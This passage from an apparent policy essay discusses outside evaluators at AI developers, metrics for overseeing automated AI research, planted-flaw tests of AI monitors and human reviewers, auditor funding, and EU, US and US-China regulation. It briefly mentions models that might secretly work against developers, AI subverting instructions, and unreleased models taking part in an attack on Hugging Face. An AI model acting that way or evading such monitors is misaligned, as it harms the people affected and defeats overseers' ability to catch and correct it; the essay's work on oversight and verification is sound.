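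Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. METR is in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

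METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The last exclusion matters for the norm on readable reasoning because an outsider can't calculate a model's opaque serial depth without knowing its architecture. METR would have to rely on Anthropic's figure or on what employees told it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Quotations in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms are narrow. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies models' internal workings,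 mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Such a rule could block publication of an engineer's admission that nobody knows why a threshold is 0.83, even though that admission would be the best evidence available.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired also see the terms as a retreat. The comparison with Anthropic is fair on access, though METR's work there has only begun, and neither arrangement tests whether engineers understand what agents have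 built.

### Measures that developers could report

Regular reporting could help outsiders decide where to look. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight. Companies could start by recording how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time and what permissions agents have. Tracking incidents in which AI subverts its instructions takes somewhat more effort, and checking afterwards how well review worked takes the most.

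Suppose a company reviewed 1,000 changes six months ago. Different engineers now study 200 of them thoroughly and find 20 serious faults. The original reviewers had caught 12 of these, so review caught about 60% of the serious faults. If that share falls while AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions, the oversight gap is probably growing.

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide whether one firm had stopped working to keep its systems understandable while its rivals continued.

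Pistillo and colleagues put more weight on tests with planted flaws. Evaluators would hide flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws, the filter for false alarms passes 50 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognize 40. The monitors catch 80% of the flaws, but the company as a whole catches only 40%. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

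Their report also asks companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as approving a large training run, and to disclose any case in which an agent made one anyway. Evaluators would test whether people use real judgment when approving proposals by slipping in flawed ones and counting how often people reject them. Companies would also report automation separately for each kind of task, because an overall figure of 26% could mean either that AI leads about a quarter of the work in every area or that it runs a few lines of research on its own.

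Some of these measures are much easier to fake than others:

| Measure | How a firm could improve the number without improving oversight | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Call the AI's decision "advice" that a manager accepted | An outsider compares the advice with the decisions |
| Retrospective checks | Recheck only simple changes | An outsider draws the sample |
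| Planted flaws caught | Plant obvious flaws or warn the reviewers | An outsider plants them without notice |
| Time from flag to fix | Close flags without fixing anything | Tamper-evident timestamps and a sample of closed flags |
| Decisions reserved for people | Publish the list and approve whatever the AI proposes | An outsider plants flawed proposals |

Tests that use planted flaws or flawed proposals are the hardest to fake when an outsider controls them, because a company can't get a good score just by writing something down. Staff surveys are probably the easiest to fake. But a good score on planted flaws mainly shows that a company can catch sabotage. To test legibility, the outsider could plant a change that works but comes with a false explanation, then see whether anyone rejects the explanation.

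The call for standardized reporting has support inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to tell governments and outside auditors how far AI has automated research, how they oversee it and how they decide to expand internal deployment. Governments could also require embedded supervisors, as they do for nuclear plants and large banks. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

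### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, and the examiner works for an agency that can penalize the bank. An evaluator invited by a developer has to worry about whether it will be invited again.

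METR is unusually open about the pressure on outside investigators, which refusing a fee only partly removes. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. In its report, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings.

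Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but an unfavorable report could cost Accenture its other business with Anthropic as well as the audit fee.

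Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. For example, every frontier developer could pay into a common fund and the new body could assign the auditors, so that a developer would gain nothing by favoring a lenient one.

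Common funding would also make it easier to compare companies, which would help each firm trust that its rivals are following a shared rule. The developers are wary because an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion, according to The Indian Express, would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but there are so few evaluators that it could leave nobody who has seen enough of two rivals to tell which one has stopped keeping its systems understandable.

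## Rules that stop at a border

A common fund for auditors would cover only the developers that a government can compel to pay into it. Developers work in a few countries and sell in most of the others, so a rule in one place that AI systems must be understandable can have opposite effects elsewhere. Firms may follow it everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two. Or they may turn to regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or changing an activity so that the stricter rule doesn't apply to it.

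Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the first outcome the Brussels effect in 2012 because so many companies follow EU rules worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of her theory to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They expected parts of it to spread through companies selling EU-compliant products abroad and other governments copying some of the rules.

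### Bradford's five conditions

The effect depends first on the size of the market. The earlier developer has $20 billion in revenue and a legibility tax of $400 million a year. If its profit margin in the EU is 30%, staying there is profitable only if its EU revenue exceeds about $1.3 billion, or 6.7% of its total revenue.

The regulator must also be able to write workable rules and punish breaches. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, but it would need examiners able to question engineers about a pipeline. Siegmann and Anderljung found signs of weak expertise in the 2021 draft, which set a nearly impossible standard by requiring training data to be "free of errors and complete".

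Bradford's third condition is strictness. If another country already demands more, firms will follow that country's rule. The EU is strict about documents, but it doesn't require engineers to understand what their agents have built, so its rules can't spread that requirement to other countries. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, also states that firms needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" when they train staff.

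The target of the rule must also be unable to move. Consumers meet this condition because they don't move abroad to get better AI products, but research may not meet it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU if the Act applied directly to research and development, whether or not a product reached the market. A mandate aimed at automated AI research would regulate research directly in this way.

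Bradford's last condition, non-divisibility, matters most for legibility. Firms follow a rule worldwide when they can't cheaply make a separate version of their product for the strict market.

### What a firm can keep inside one market

Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in development a product has to split into two versions. A firm can inform Europeans that its chatbot is an AI by making a small change to the interface, but a requirement about training data may force the firm to train a second model.

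| Requirement | Can a firm meet it for the EU alone? | What customers elsewhere probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manual | Yes | The same manual, because copying it costs almost nothing |
| Logs of a system's use | Yes, with a software setting | Logs, if they ask for them |
| File explaining the training pipeline | The firm can show it to EU regulators only | A model with an explanation they can't see |
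| Pipeline that engineers can explain before training starts | Only by training a second model | The same legible model, if the firm stays in the EU |

The manual shows that a rule can also spread because following it everywhere is cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung thought documentation was reasonably likely to spread for this reason, but boilerplate documentation would spread just as easily. A copied law may also change little. More than a dozen countries adopted laws modeled on the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, although it had led to few significant court cases even in the EU.

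Understanding is harder to confine within a border. If an engineer learns why the duplicates threshold is 0.83 so that she can explain it to a European inspector, she still knows the reason when the company sells the model in Texas. However, the company can let only the European inspector question her. Americans would then get a more understandable model but could not verify this.

The drawback of non-divisibility is that a firm that can't confine a requirement to the EU pays more to comply, so it has more reason to withhold its product there. The firm in the earlier example would pay $400 million to serve Europe legally, whereas a manual might cost it a few thousand.

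### How the AI Act reaches providers abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems abroad if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, it can cover an American firm whose software screens job applicants for a French employer. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. The 2026 amendments did not change the Act's territorial scope.

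A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by training its model in Nevada, though it can by not selling in Europe. It may also be able to keep some work outside the Act by not selling the result. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that rewrites the training pipeline for a commercial model counts as "essential" to that product.

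### The ways out

Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in the EU several times, and usually blamed regulation. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release its Apple Intelligence features to European customers that year because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, and Apple was in a dispute with the European Commission over what the Act required.

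A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not release its next image-processing Llama models in the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The license for those models excluded European companies, while text-only versions remained available. Reports at the time traced the problem to data protection law, since the Irish regulator had just asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts. The regulatory obstacle was real, but outsiders can't tell whether it made the release impossible or just less convenient. Neither company was avoiding a duty to keep its systems understandable.

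Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it complies. Nobody outside Meta knows how much work it saved by refusing.

The clearest case of a separate version comes from cars. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe, to comply with revised rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. The rules are well established as the cause, and Tesla made the change late enough in the product's development that it took little work. No frontier developer seems to have trained a separate, more legible model for Europe. A developer would find it easier to offer Europeans an older model.

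Keeping a model for internal use is the hardest way of avoiding the rules to detect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that unreleased OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. There is no evidence that OpenAI had held those models back to avoid a rule, but the case shows that a model can do damage outside the company before any rule about products applies to it.

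### Whether developers move

The evidence that regulation drives AI development abroad is thin, and much of it consists of warnings. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill could drive engineers out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California passed a lighter law a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

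Research on the EU's data protection regulation doesn't settle whether companies move to avoid regulation. The evidence on innovation is weak and inconclusive, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Interviews with German start-ups found no clear effect, while other work reported that the law had stifled innovation. Even a fall in European investment wouldn't show that any company had moved. Siegmann and Anderljung expect compliance costs to affect where manufacturers using AI build new facilities more than whether they close old ones. If AI developers behave the same way, the effect would be hard to see, because there is no record of the laboratories that companies never opened.

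There is better evidence that developers can move their computing abroad when the pressure is strong enough. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers could rent restricted American chips in overseas data centers until the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. Those developers couldn't legally buy the chips, which is a much stronger reason to go abroad than a 2% legibility tax. Still, a developer that can rent computing power in another country can also run its research agents there. A mandate on automated research would have to apply to the company wherever it runs its agents, because a mandate tied to the location of the data center would be too easy to evade.

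### The fight over US state laws

Within the United States, firms complain about too many rules rather than gaps between them. The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission as the main attempts. None of these is a statute, so state laws on frontier AI stand for now.

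The executive order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. By late November 2026 the task force had not won a decisive ruling, but some states had retreated. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House called a bill on frontier AI "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that federal pressure worked.

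Congress has been more reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a shorter override that two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in June. Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reporting.

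That version would probably have stopped a state from requiring the team audit described earlier. It would not have restricted state purchasing, so California could still have demanded the audit as a customer. Trahan is now rewriting the bill. An outline she released on November 19 would make the federal law a minimum and allow stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

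Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The industry still wants one national standard. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, predicted on December 1 that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from strict states. He was mainly concerned about smaller businesses. A strict national standard could provide the consistency he wants just as well as a weak one would.

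### Accepting another country's audit

Governments could make stricter rules less work to follow by recognizing each other's audits. If five countries each required the 300-hour team audit described earlier, the work would take 1,500 hours, compared with 300 if all five accepted the same audit. Product safety rules provide a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung note that New Zealand accepts products with the EU's CE mark, a maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules, without further checks. The AI Act also lets the EU authorize assessors from countries with which it has an agreement.

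Countries can rely on each other's audits only if the audits test the same thing. Otherwise, a developer would get certified in the country with the easiest audit and use that certificate everywhere. The EU lets providers assess themselves for most high-risk uses, so a country that accepted those assessments would mostly be taking the provider's word. Regulators would also have to tell each other when an audit result lapsed.

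### What the US and China have agreed to discuss

Recognition is plausible among allies, but many American developers worry most about Chinese competitors. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's hopes for the talks, which he expected to cover how to test models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

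That last aim comes close to legibility, but a manager can be in charge of a system that nobody understands. The talks also haven't produced any binding duty. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for joint work on safety. An incident channel could help in an emergency, but only if the government concerned is willing to admit the incident.

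### Checking a rival's computers

IFP wants the two governments to use these talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. It argues that countries often won't sign arms control agreements unless they can check each other's compliance. With today's tools, checking an AI agreement would mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. IFP describes four less intrusive methods:

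- Meters in a data center record limited signals such as power use, to show what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips help prove claims about how someone has used them.
- Automatic spot checks rerun a small sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- A trusted AI system inspects confidential files, answers a narrow question such as whether the agreement was broken, and then has its memory wiped.

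If a developer misdescribes one job in 100 and the checker reruns 300 jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one misdescribed job is about 95%. But spot checks can't find work in an undeclared data center, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden computing power.

None of these methods is ready. Even by an optimistic count, IFP says, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical problem. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund prototypes and build a fully verifiable data center. It also suggests a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. The contest is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a government relies on the technology.

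All of this verifies how a company uses its computers. A meter might show that a rival started a large training run before its engineers were due to sign off on the pipeline, but it couldn't show whether the engineers who signed off understood it. The AI inspector might help more, by comparing an engineer's recorded answers with what the code does and reporting only whether she passed. Both countries would first have to trust the inspector.

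### When a mandate hands over the lead

Opponents of unilateral mandates say that a country that adopts them slows down and a less careful rival takes the lead. IFP partly agrees. It thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today through the courts, but that doing so alone might put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

How much a national rule disadvantages domestic developers depends largely on whether it covers models sold in the country or research done there. If every model sold there must come from a pipeline people can understand, foreign developers have to take on the same burden to compete in that market. Domestic developers then lose ground only in other markets, and only if they can't limit the requirement to the models they sell at home. A rule on domestic research binds only domestic developers, so the claim that it puts them at a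 disadvantage is much stronger.

The size of the delay matters as much. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models trail the American frontier by about eight months. Suppose studying a pipeline before each new model takes 150 working days of labor, as in the earlier example, and ten engineers share the work. Training then starts three weeks later. With three models a year, the leader loses nine weeks a year, and a rival that keeps its old pace would need almost four years to catch up. If the rule instead halved the leader's speed, the rival would catch up in about 16 months.

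These figures assume that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that learns by copying American models would slow down too. The figures also leave out any time the leader saves by repairing faults faster. A country can also protect its lead in other ways, such as controls on chip exports.

The claim is therefore right when a rule binds only domestic development, uses up a large part of the country's lead, and the country has a capable rival that would be more dangerous in front. A ban on unreadable reasoning could meet all three conditions if such reasoning were ten times as efficient as readable reasoning. Testing engineers on the few stages that could do the most damage would shorten the lead by only days, and a country could require that without waiting for others.
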